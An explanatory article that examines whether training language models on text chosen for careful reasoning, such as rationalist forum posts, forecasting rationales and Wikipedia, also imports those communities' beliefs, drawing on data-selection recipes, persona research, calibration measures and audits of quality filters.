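# Does training text chosen for careful reasoning also import a community's beliefs?

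## The question, and how writing style could carry beliefs

Large language models learn to write by training on enormous amounts of existing text. Developers now score documents for quality, drop the worst and repeat the best. They could also score for honest reasoning, favouring documents whose writers cite evidence, admit doubt and treat opposing views fairly. Selecting text this way would produce a high-virtue corpus. It is an open question whether a model trained on more of this text would acquire only the habits of reasoning or also the opinions of the people who tend to write this way.

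Suppose a developer scores several hundred million web pages for careful reasoning and trains a model several times on the top scorers. Many of these pages come from rationalist forums, whose members discuss how to reason well, forecasting platforms, where users attach probabilities to future events, and Wikipedia. The finished model hedges more than its predecessor did, using phrases such as "probably" or "I would guess" to mark claims as less than certain. Its answers about the risks of AI are also closer to the ones common on the forums. Better reasoning may have led it to those answers, or it may have absorbed a community-specific belief, meaning a view much more common in one writing community than among other informed people. The developer cannot tell which from the finished model, because the same pages contained both the opinions and the epistemic style (how a text handles evidence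 and doubt, as distinct from what it claims). This is a confound, meaning that two features vary together and nobody can tell their effects apart.

The case is invented, but the scoring step is routine. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to grade each of the roughly 500 million documents in a corpus on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They scored harm, but a score for honest reasoning could be used in the same way.

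### Training stages and upweighting

The basic task in training a language model is to predict the next word, as Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) explain for lay readers in *Language Models*. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model does this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, papers and code, while the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any document but is not yet an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by giving it dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforcing the replies they like, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic.

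Many recipes now put another stage, midtraining, in between. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which documents a model has trained on, defines midtraining as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with progressively smaller adjustments. Some researchers count this as the end of pretraining, but the distinction doesn't matter here. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. It takes little compute compared with the other stages, which makes it attractive for experiments.

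Upweighting a source means giving it a larger share of the training text than its natural share, by sampling or repeating it more often. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI did this with Wikipedia, which supplied 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available, or 0.6%, but made up 3% of the training mixture. OpenAI trained the model on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. A sentence on Wikipedia got nearly eight times the exposure of a sentence on an ordinary web page.

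*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits every data selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to set whether the document is included zero, one or several times. One example of a utility function is the likelihood that a text is a Wikipedia article. With that function, a text counts as "high quality" only to the extent that it resembles what one community, Wikipedia's editors, writes.

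By 2025 the repetition had moved from named sources to scores. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the complete recipe for *Olmo 3*, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04% of its pretraining mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, with no repetition at all. Web pages make up 76%, and here the quality filter, a program that scores documents for inclusion, does the upweighting. The team trained the filter to tell chat and instruction data, together with answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, from ordinary web text. They then sorted the web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers by score. In the example they give, the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the model trains on the top 5% seven times. Seven was also the ceiling that they settled on by experiment. (A filter may favour certain topics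 along with good prose, which is why the sorting by topic comes first.)

A small archive of careful writing would matter little at the scale of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues say that small, valuable sources belong in midtraining. One pass through a hypothetical forum archive of 300 million tokens would make up 0.005% of a pretraining run of 6 trillion tokens. In a midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens, the size that Olmo 3 used, one pass would make up 0.3% and seven passes 2.1%. Questions and answers generated from Wikipedia make up 3% of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture, about seventy times Wikipedia's share of pretraining. If a developer wanted to teach reasoning habits from a few good sources, those sources would probably get substantial weight in midtraining, and so would any unwanted beliefs they carried.

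### Four possible imports and how to measure them

The developer wants the model to learn the community's calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often claims prove true. The model might also take over the community's vocabulary, favourite topics or beliefs. Each of these can happen without the others, but saying "the model has picked up the community's views" conflates them.

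Vocabulary is the easiest to measure. A researcher can list marked terms, words far more common in the community than elsewhere, and count how many the model uses per 1,000 words of output before and after the change in training text. Programs already look for hedges in a similar way. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) puts contested questions to a model, such as what caused the Bronze Age collapse, and flags every answer that contains no hedge. The prompts must not tell the model to sound certain, since the aim is to catch what it does without being asked. This flag captures less information than a rate would, because a single "may" clears a page of otherwise overconfident text.

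For topics, the natural measure is the share of answers that mention a subject unprompted. An evaluator can ask the model 200 open questions that do not raise the subject, such as questions about career choices or the next fifty years, and count the answers that mention it. If 14 answers mention AI risk, the share is 7%, which is again compared with the result for the model before the change. A model can mention a subject more often without its beliefs about it changing, so this share needs to be kept separate from any measure of belief.

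Testing for imported beliefs requires checking whether a model's answers shift on held-out questions, meaning questions about matters the added text does not discuss. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) has the right design. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of text about economics alone, then measured how far each result moved from the original model on other subjects. The balanced version shows how training on economics affects a model regardless of slant. The equivalent control for careful prose would be the same quantity of equally careful prose by people outside the community. A shift in belief is not in itself an error, because the community might be right, and a model that reasons better might adopt its view on the merits. The control can show whether careful reasoning habits alone were enough to produce the shift.

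Calibration has standard formulas. Let a model give probability $p_i$ to claim $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not. Over $N$ claims the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

and lower is better. For the calibration error, sort the claims into bins by stated probability and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that were true:

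$$\text{Calibration error}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of claims in bin $b$. A model that says 80% about ten claims, eight of them true, has a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. If it says 100% about the same ten, both figures are 0.2. It is worth reporting both, because a model can get a perfect calibration error by answering 50% to evenly split yes-or-no questions about which it knows nothing. Its Brier score of 0.25 gives it away.

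Counting hedges is not a substitute for measuring calibration. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the wording of an answer reveals that a model made it up. Phrases like "I'm not certain" were weak signals, since training can teach a model the phrases without teaching it when to use them. Even combinations of several text features never scored above 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy is not a substitute either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) separates accuracy from epistemic honesty because a model can often be right and still claim more certainty than it has. So a high-virtue corpus could make a model hedge more without changing its calibration, and also import some beliefs, which would be close to the worst result for the developer.

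### Source inference

Writing style could carry beliefs through source inference, the hypothesis that a model infers what kind of author wrote a text and then predicts that author's other traits. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a model continuing a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. The model needs some idea of what else a person who believed this would believe, even though few such people exist and the belief is presumably false. Minder and colleagues describe the same idea using the term persona, meaning the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these persist, inferring them early makes the rest of the text easier to predict, and pretraining rewards only prediction.

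In an invented example, a community writes 1,000 of 100,000 texts, or 1%. The careful style appears in 50% of the community's texts and 1% of the others. Belief B appears in 80% of the community's texts and 20% of the others. Within each group, a text's style is unrelated to whether it expresses B.

| | All texts | Careful style | Careful style and belief B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
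| Everyone else | 99,000 | 990 | 198 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,490 | 598 |

The community writes only 1% of all texts but 500 of the 1,490 careful ones, or about 34%. Of the careful texts, 598 express B, about 40%, compared with 21% of all texts. Hedging and citing evidence do not themselves support B in this example. The careful style makes B more likely only because it makes the author more likely to belong to the community.

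Suppose the developer now repeats every careful text seven times. The community's share of the training text rises from 1% to just under 4%, but the share of all texts that express B rises only from 21% to 22%. The share among careful texts stays at 40%. A model that matched the average opinion in its training text would hardly change. The worry is that a model will learn to answer in the careful style and then fill in the opinions that usually go with it.

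By the same arithmetic, adding about 1,455 careful texts whose authors reject B would break the link between careful style and B, because B would then be no more common among careful texts than in the corpus as a whole (about 20% in both). That addition is less than 1.5% of the corpus, though it roughly doubles the number of careful texts. Careful texts by a cross-section of outsiders would also help, but more slowly, because a fifth of those authors hold B. It would take 4,510 of them to lower the rate among careful texts from 40% to 25%. Even if all 990 existing texts by careful outsiders came from people who rejected B, the community's 400 texts would keep the rate at 27%.

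That is what an ideal predictor would do. Andreas checked that a trained network does something similar in a toy world with three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some another, and some both. He generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small network on them. By the fifth step of a document, a simple statistical readout of the network's internal state identified the author's type 98% of the time. When he set that state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. However, his authors have beliefs but no prose style, so the experiment shows that a network can infer one belief from another. He also warns that real models make such inferences far less cleanly.

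Writing style might carry beliefs only if such traits tend to occur together. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes each author by both beliefs and style, and supposes that authors fall into clusters with shared features. It tests the clustering with invented arithmetic operators, each with a true and a false meaning, so that the same sum might come out as 5 or as 1. Each simulated author tended towards one meaning or the other. For a test group of authors, the network was trained on answers for three operators and had to predict answers for a fourth. When the training data also contained authors who were reliably truthful on all four operators and one who was reliably untruthful, the network predicted true answers from the most truthful author in the test group and false answers from the least truthful. In a comparison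 run, the authors included for all four operators were each truthful on only two, with little overlap, and the network predicted false answers even from the most truthful author in the test group. A trait therefore carries over when it belongs to a recognisable cluster. Recognition was easy in this test because every equation came with its author's name, whereas a model trained on web pages has to work from the prose.

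Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They ask of any training example, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?", and expect training on it to push the assistant towards that sort of character. If they are right, an assistant that learns to hedge and cite like a forum member may also move towards the forum member's views on subjects that its new training text didn't cover. They are unsure how complete this account is.

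### The rival account

Another possibility is that a model learns style and claims as separate patterns. Where hedges go depends on the kind of sentence, while what people say about AI risk depends mostly on the subject, and a model has plenty of text on that subject to learn from. If so, training a model on careful prose about gardening would make it more careful without changing its opinions about AI.

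Upweighting careful texts could strengthen the association between careful writing and B, which the developer would like the model to ignore. In the invented example, knowing that a text is careful improves a guess about B by about 0.14 bits, where one bit is the information in the outcome of a fair coin toss. This gain arises only in careful texts, which make up 1.5% of the corpus. Because the link improves predictions so little and so rarely, training only weakly favors learning it, and a small model might never do so. Repeating the careful texts seven times makes the gain come up more often, since they then fill almost 10% of the training text.

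Both accounts predict that a model trained on a forum's arguments for B will move towards B, so upweighting a whole forum and watching the answers change cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the added text has the style but never mentions B. Source inference predicts that the model will still shift towards B, provided that style and belief appeared together somewhere in the earlier training text, and that it will also shift towards the community's other characteristic beliefs. If style and claims are separate, the model will hedge more often but its beliefs will not change. Fine-tuning experiments, where researchers control every sentence of the added text, come closest to this test.

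Writers who reject B offer another way to distinguish the two explanations. Under source inference, their effect depends on their style. Adding 1,455 careful dissenters removes the link between careful writing and B, while adding the same number of careless ones leaves B in 40% of careful texts. If a model learns each claim separately, a dissenting text has the same effect however it is written.

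A further test needs no training. A researcher could ask the same model one question twice, once in plain words and once in the forum's hedged, evidence-citing style, with nothing in either version that bears on the answer. Source inference predicts that the model will agree more with B when the question is worded carefully, and the rival account predicts no difference.

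## What rationalist, forecasting and Wikipedia texts contain

Rationalist forums, forecasting platforms and Wikipedia all reward evidence and fairness, but they handle doubt differently and cover different topics. The confound between careful reasoning and community beliefs therefore varies by source and, for LessWrong, by year.

### LessWrong and the rationalist blogs

LessWrong, the main rationalist forum, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog written mainly by the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to a short history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the neighbouring effective altruism movement, the blog began in 2006, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 with his own posts as its first content. Yudkowsky was also an early theorist of AI safety, so the forum's founding lessons on reasoning came from someone already writing about the dangers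 of AI.

Members have turned several reasoning habits into visible conventions. Many attach a numerical probability to a claim instead of writing "probably". Some open a post with an "epistemic status", a note on how sure they are and how much work they put in. Before answering an opponent, they may "steelman" the opposing view, or state it in its best form. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of the forum's posts about AI risk, the site upholds its norms by having moderators review each newcomer's first contribution and letting readers vote posts and comments up or down. Votes from members who have earned many votes themselves count for more. This can reward careful argument, but it also gives established members more say over which opinions rank highest.

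The conventions come with a vocabulary. The terms below are some of those that Han regards as clichés in *Rat Traps*, a critical 2024 essay about rationalist blogs.

| Term | Plain translation | Reasoning habit behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Updating | Changing how sure one is after seeing evidence | Revising beliefs |
| Bayesian | Treating beliefs as probabilities that evidence raises or lowers | Revising beliefs |
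| Nutpicking | Judging a group by its silliest members | Fairness to opponents (the term is a warning) |
| Inferential distance | How much a listener must learn before an argument makes sense | Explaining from the start |
| Ugh field | A subject someone avoids because it is unpleasant to think about | Facing unwelcome facts |
| Orthogonal | Unrelated | None |
| Legibility | How easily an outside authority can record and manage something | None |

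A writer can practise every habit in the last column without using any of these terms. The terms are also weaker evidence of membership than they used to be because, as Han observes, much of the glossary has spread through Silicon Valley. Some of them, such as "Bayesian" and "orthogonal", were ordinary technical words in statistics and mathematics long before the forum existed. Anyone counting marked terms in a model's output needs to compare the result with technical writing as well as ordinary web pages.

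Han also complains that imitators lack substance. They sound sober, balanced and numerical, but draw on the same few books and cite one another's blogs. This is one reader's opinion, not a measurement. If Han is right, a scorer that rewards citations would give high marks to posts whose sources all come from inside the community.

AI became the dominant topic on LessWrong only after 2021. The forum sorts its posts under six core tags: rationality, AI, world modelling, world optimisation, community and practical advice. In 2021 no tag covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of posts about AI rose sharply while most other tags stayed about the same, and AI often filled almost the whole front page. AI's share was higher among posts with more votes. A developer who kept only the best-rated posts would therefore get a larger proportion of text about AI, and one who used only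 posts up to 2021 would get a much smaller proportion. The EA Forum shifted in the same direction, with AI safety becoming its biggest topic in 2023, according to *EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of that year's discussions.

The content of the AI posts has changed too. *From Paperclips to Bombs* compared 884 posts from November 2021 to November 2023 with two sets of example sentences, one about abstract dangers, such as tiny machines that take apart all matter on Earth to make paperclips, and one about present dangers, such as users tricking ChatGPT into harmful answers. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the posts shifted towards present dangers, though most authors wrote about both. People checked the sorting on only 40 posts, so the direction of the shift is more trustworthy than its size.

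The study also borrows a distinction between probabilistic thinking, about how likely an event is, and "possibilistic" thinking, about how bad it could be. It treats the forum's attention to worst cases as a way of reasoning, separate from any judgement that the worst is likely. This habit would be hard to classify as either epistemic style or belief. A scorer might reward it as thoroughness, and a model that learned it might mention catastrophes more often without rating them as more likely.

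### Forecasters' rationales

Forecasting platforms post questions with deadlines, such as whether North Korea will launch a missile before October. Some users give a short written argument, or rationale, for their probability. Because every question eventually has a known answer, researchers can check which habits of reasoning go with accurate forecasts, which they can't do with most forum posts.

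Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied the explanations that forecasters wrote for their predictions in tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. They used programs to score features of 27,507 rationales from 2019, written by 485 forecasters, and another 69,263 from 2010 to 2015. They then correlated each forecaster's average score on a feature with that forecaster's accuracy.

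One of the most useful habits was citing a comparison class, a set of similar past events that shows how often such things happen. On a question about North Korean missiles, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's craving for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which at least gives a starting point for a probability. Using comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.18 in 2019 and 0.32 in the earlier tournaments. Weighing considerations that pull in different directions had similar correlations, at 0.20 and 0.28. Giving many reasons for one side correlated at only 0.11 in 2019, about the same as simply writing more (0.12). Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

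Hedging was less consistently correlated with accuracy. For tentative words such as "maybe" and "seems", the correlation was 0.17 in 2019 but 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the earlier and larger set. Training in probabilistic reasoning made forecasters more accurate, but trained forecasters used slightly fewer tentative words in rationales of the same length.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform. The accurate forecasters expressed uncertainty more often, quoted outside sources more often, referred more to the past and wrote longer rationales (69 tokens on average, against 47). But in company earnings forecasts by 19 financial analysts, the more accurate forecasts contained fewer statements of uncertainty.

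The two results are compatible, because a good forecaster may hedge more than other people overall and still hedge least on the claims most likely to be true, as a well-calibrated writer should. Zong and colleagues suggest this explanation, though 19 analysts are too few to test it properly. If they are right, a filter that scores whole documents for hedging would favour people who hedge a lot, whether or not they hedge on the right claims.

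One experiment in the IARPA tournaments resembles a developer rewarding text that looks careful. Some forecasters knew that the organisers would grade their rationales on how well they followed guidelines for good reasoning. Karvetski and colleagues report that this grading added about 21 words to a rationale but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for working in teams. Forecasters' own accounts of their reasoning also predicted accuracy poorly. Ticking a box to say that they had considered a comparison class correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's scoring of what they had written.

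Rationales also contain clues about who wrote them, which source inference would need. Zong and colleagues trained classifiers that, given only the text, could tell a top-500 forecaster from a bottom-500 one about 70% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. "It seems unlikely" and "based on the" counted in a forecaster's favour. Phrases that counted against a forecaster included "it will be" and "the west", the second of which has more to do with the subject than with the reasoning. A filter trained to recognise good forecasters could therefore learn topics as well as reasoning habits.

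The people who set a forecasting tournament's questions largely decide its topics. In the 2019 tournament, 70% of the 399 questions concerned politics and international relations, 14% economics and finance, 8% health, and 4% technology, including questions about nuclear accidents and a telecoms merger. Training a model on the forecasters' rationales might make it talk more about elections and missile tests, but would do little to make it bring up AI.

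Forecasters have since made predictions about AI too, often without publishing their reasoning. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that even top forecasters' published work on AI contains few complete arguments. It cites the forecasts in a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous AI capabilities, which lists some points of disagreement but doesn't make a full case for any position.

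Rationales are scarce. Zong and colleagues kept only 13% of the predictions they collected, after discarding those with little or no text and those by infrequent users. The 2019 tournament's usable rationales come to about 2 million words, so one pass through them would make up roughly 0.003% of a midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens. A developer would probably have to repeat them many times, or generate imitations, to see much effect. But the developer could select authors by how accurate their past forecasts were instead of by how careful they sound.

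### Wikipedia

Three rules govern what Wikipedia's editors may write. Neutrality requires them to present the significant views on a subject fairly and in proportion to their support in reliable sources. Verifiability means readers must be able to check claims against a published source. The ban on original research means editors may not add their own conclusions, even correct ones. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying the neutrality rule, notes that Wikipedia can therefore cover only what reliable sources have already documented.

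Under these rules, a Wikipedia editor who wrote "I'd put this at 70%", as a forum member might, would be breaking the ban on original research. The editor can report that a named forecaster said 70%, or that historians disagree. Readers learn who holds each view and where to check it, but rarely how sure the article's writers are. Upweighting Wikipedia would give a model many examples of attributing claims to sources and few of stating confidence.

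Wikipedia's editing history shows how editors apply the neutrality rule to single sentences. The Wiki Neutrality Corpus, one of the datasets used in *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (2025), contains 180,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a biased sentence and an editor's more neutral version. Both sentences in a pair cover the same subject in different words, and ordinary collections of text rarely contain such pairs.

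Wikipedia articles can be politically slanted despite the site's neutrality rules. One way to measure slant, described in Wikipedia's article on its own ideological bias, is to look for phrases that one party in the US Congress uses more than the other. Republicans tend to say "death tax", while Democrats say "estate tax". In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) looked for 1,000 such phrases in 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics. Each pair consisted of a Wikipedia article and an Encyclopædia Britannica article on the same topic, as they stood in June 2012.

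Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic on average, Wikipedia more so. The gap in slant was statistically reliable on only four of 23 topics, with Wikipedia more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration. Much of the overall difference came from length, since Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words to Britannica's 1,778 and longer articles contain more partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral. The per-word figure is probably more relevant to training, because a model learns from words rather than whole articles. Articles with more revisions were less biased, but doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias only about half as large as the rise associated with doubling the length.

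Counting phrases measures only word choice. More recently, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models rate entire articles about 1,394 politicians, using an eight-point definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's rule. On average, the models rated 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles as biased. Claude rated 65% as biased and DeepSeek 10%, so the average depends heavily on which models are used.

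Politicians from parties more favourable to LGBT equality or to immigration had slightly warmer articles, while a party's position on economic policy made no reliable difference. A shift of one standard deviation towards LGBT equality raised the rating by only 0.08 on a scale from −2 to 2. Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human readers. All four models were probably also trained on Wikipedia, and may rate its tone as neutral. In a test on 100 pairs of articles, removing the definition from the instructions left 86% of ratings unchanged, but removing it would not correct a preference acquired in training.

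*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* distinguishes the slant that can arise when editors choose sources selectively from slant in the sources themselves. A model would absorb both kinds, but only the slant from editors' choices would clearly be a community-specific belief, because many other informed people share a slant that runs through the reliable sources.

Gaps in coverage are harder to quantify. Greenstein and Zhu note that Wikipedia covers subjects traditionally associated with women in less depth than those associated with men. Vlahos and colleagues looked up 6,846 members of government from around the world in English Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's model Grok. Only 1,836 (27%) had an article in both. Some of the others may be missing only from Grokipedia, so this is weak evidence of how many officeholders Wikipedia leaves out.

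### One claim in three manners

The differences are easier to see in a single invented claim: a new speed limit of 30 km/h will reduce road injuries in the town of Harrowmere next year. A LessWrong post might put it like this:

> Epistemic status: fairly confident, one afternoon of reading. My prior was that drivers ignore speed limits, but I've updated. Injuries fell in three of the four nearby towns that tried this. The steelman of the other side is that those three towns also rebuilt their junctions. I'd put 75% on injuries falling here.

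A forecaster answering a question about next year's injuries might write:

> Injuries fell in three of four nearby towns with the same limit, so the base rate is 75%. But those three also rebuilt their junctions, and numbers this small can rise by chance. On the other hand, our limit comes with speed cameras. I'm staying at 75%.

The Wikipedia article on Harrowmere might contain this:

> The council expects the limit to reduce road injuries. According to a 2025 county report, injuries fell in three of four nearby towns that introduced the same limit. Opponents attribute the fall to rebuilt junctions.

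| | Words that carry doubt | Words that carry evidence | Words that only signal membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | "fairly confident", "I'd put 75% on" | "one afternoon of reading", "three of the four nearby towns", "rebuilt their junctions" | "Epistemic status", "prior", "updated", "steelman" |
| Forecast | "can rise by chance", "75%" | "three of four nearby towns", "rebuilt their junctions", "speed cameras" | "base rate" |
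| Wikipedia article | "expects", "attribute" | "a 2025 county report", "three of four nearby towns", "rebuilt junctions" | None |

The words in the last column count as membership signals because plain words could convey the same meaning. "Updated" means that the writer has changed their mind, and "base rate" indicates where the first 75% came from. Without losing any doubt or evidence, the LessWrong post could begin, "I'm fairly confident after an afternoon of reading. I used to think that drivers ignored speed limits, but I've changed my mind." The Wikipedia version attributes the doubt to the council and its opponents, and takes no position on who is right.

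Replacing the jargon might not hide where the post came from. The writer would still open with a note on their confidence, admit a change of mind, give the other side's best argument and end with a number. A reader who knew the forum could probably guess the source from that sequence alone, and a language model might too.

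## Audits of the filters and scorers that select training text

A high-virtue corpus will contain whatever documents the scoring program has learned to rate highly. Researchers have audited several quality filters by running them on text whose topic, author or reliability they already knew. These filters select for general quality or educational value, not honest reasoning, but a scorer for honest reasoning would probably use the same methods.

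### How a filter learns what to reward

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes how many filters learn from examples. The developer picks a reference set, a small collection of texts that count as good, and samples an equal number of ordinary web pages. A program turns each text into a list of numbers that summarises its wording and content. A classifier, in this case a simple statistical model, learns to tell the two groups apart. It then scores every page in the corpus from 0 to 1 by how likely the page is to belong to the reference set. The developer chooses a threshold and keeps the pages above it, for example the top 10%.

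Nothing in this procedure tells the classifier which differences between the groups matter. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ among the reference texts and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ its probability among ordinary pages. An ideal classifier gives it the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

In an invented example, a developer uses highly rated forum posts as the reference set for a classifier. Of these posts, 80% contain a hedge, compared with 40% of ordinary pages, and half are about AI, compared with one ordinary page in a thousand. On hedging alone, a page with a hedge scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. On subject alone, a page about AI scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.001), or 0.998. The developer wanted careful reasoning, but the classifier would score pages about AI far higher than pages that hedge.

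Under this formula, a page also scores well if its features are much more common in the reference set than on the web, even if they are not typical of the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on increasingly strict selections of web pages. With two of their reference sets, models trained on strict selections were worse at predicting the reference texts than a model trained on the whole corpus. They then divided one reference set into tenths by score. As the selection became stricter, predictions improved for the top-scoring tenth and got sharply worse for the bottom-scoring tenth. A filter based on forum posts might likewise select pages that resemble the forum's most distinctive posts, and careful posts in plain language might have little influence on the selection.

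Other filters start from written criteria. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter, a large language model rated web pages for educational value, and a much smaller model, fast enough to score the whole web, learned to reproduce the ratings. A developer could write similar criteria for honest reasoning, with points for citing evidence, admitting doubt and answering objections. Such criteria make the intended quality explicit, unlike a set of examples. But the small model learns only from pages and their ratings, so it can still learn to favor anything that tends to accompany a high rating.

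One such feature is the source of a text, which classifiers can recognise from faint clues. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, took three collections of web pages that different teams had drawn from the same public archive and cleaned in similar ways. A small language model assigned passages to the right collection 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On two of the collections it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time. Its accuracy was still 79.5% after another model had rewritten the passages, but fell to 66% when the rewriting instructions also discouraged lists, line breaks and other formatting. With six sources as different as Wikipedia and computer code, accuracy was 98.25%. Text generated by models trained on these collections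 also carried recognisable traces of them. A forum with its own conventions should be easier to recognise than a method of cleaning web pages.

### Whether scores track the intended quality

One test of a quality filter is whether it gives accurate text higher scores. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages by their words and short phrases. They ran it on about 17,600 articles from news outlets rated high or low for factual reliability, and found no statistically significant difference in scores (p = 0.085). The filter may give high scores to any ordinary newspaper prose, which unreliable outlets can also write. The ratings applied to whole outlets, so some articles from the unreliable ones may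 have been accurate, but a filter that tracked factuality should still have shown a clear gap.

The filter also did poorly at recognising good essays. Gururangan and colleagues ran it on 12,100 essays from an English exam, and its scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the human examiners' grades. The exam question mattered much more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored 67 percentage points higher than those on the question used for comparison, while a high grade was associated with a gain of only 3 points. Essays on travelling in a group scored badly even when they were well written.

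This filter dates from 2020 and uses only short phrases, so filters based on written criteria might do better. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three of them. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Average scores rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 5. Depending on the filter, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages passed the usual threshold of 3 only after the rewrite. There was no comparison rewrite in another style, so it is hard to tell whether Wikipedia's conventions or the language model's fluent prose raised the scores.

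Some of the problem came from the ratings the filters learned to reproduce. When master's students applied the same criteria to 100 pages, their ratings averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked the pages whose scores changed most in the rewrite, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Still, the gap suggests that developers should check a language model's ratings for honest reasoning against human ratings before training a filter on them. A page could score higher by including "I'm fairly confident" and a list of objections. Similarly, forecasters who knew their rationales would be graded wrote more but did not forecast much better.

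All three filters also have a limit of 512 tokens, less than a page of print. A scorer for honest reasoning that read only the first 512 tokens of each document would detect a forum post's "epistemic status" but miss objections that the writer answers near the end. Its scores would then depend more on signs that the writer belongs to the community than on the reasoning.

### Topic, format and length

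Gururangan and colleagues ran their rebuilt filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points. Newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas also scored higher, but by much less. Scores rose by only one point with each doubling of local home values, and all the school and area characteristics together accounted for 14% of the variation between schools.

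Using words such as "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. Forum members and forecasters usually express doubt in the first person, so running a general quality filter before scoring for honest reasoning might remove some of the text in which writers say how sure they are.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) carried out a much larger audit in *AboutMe*, using 10.3 million websites whose creators had described themselves on an "about" page. They tested six quality filters and four filters that check whether a page is in English. Topic often affected the quality classifiers' scores more than where the creators came from or whether they were individuals or organisations. A classifier trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to gave especially high scores to pages by game developers. Keeping only the top-scoring 10% of all pages would keep 43% of theirs.

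Filters trained on the same reference texts can favour different topics. Two of the filters in *AboutMe* were trained on Wikipedia: one was a classifier that told Wikipedia from ordinary web pages, and the other measured how predictable a page was to a simple model of Wikipedia's word sequences. Lucy and colleagues ranked 50 topics by the average score each filter gave them, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.382, where 1 would mean the same order. The predictability filter's ranking correlated much more strongly (0.860) with that of a program that only checks whether a page is in English. Two developers could therefore start from the same examples of careful writing and end up with quite different subjects in their corpora. These correlations compare topic averages, so they don't show how often the filters disagree about individual pages.

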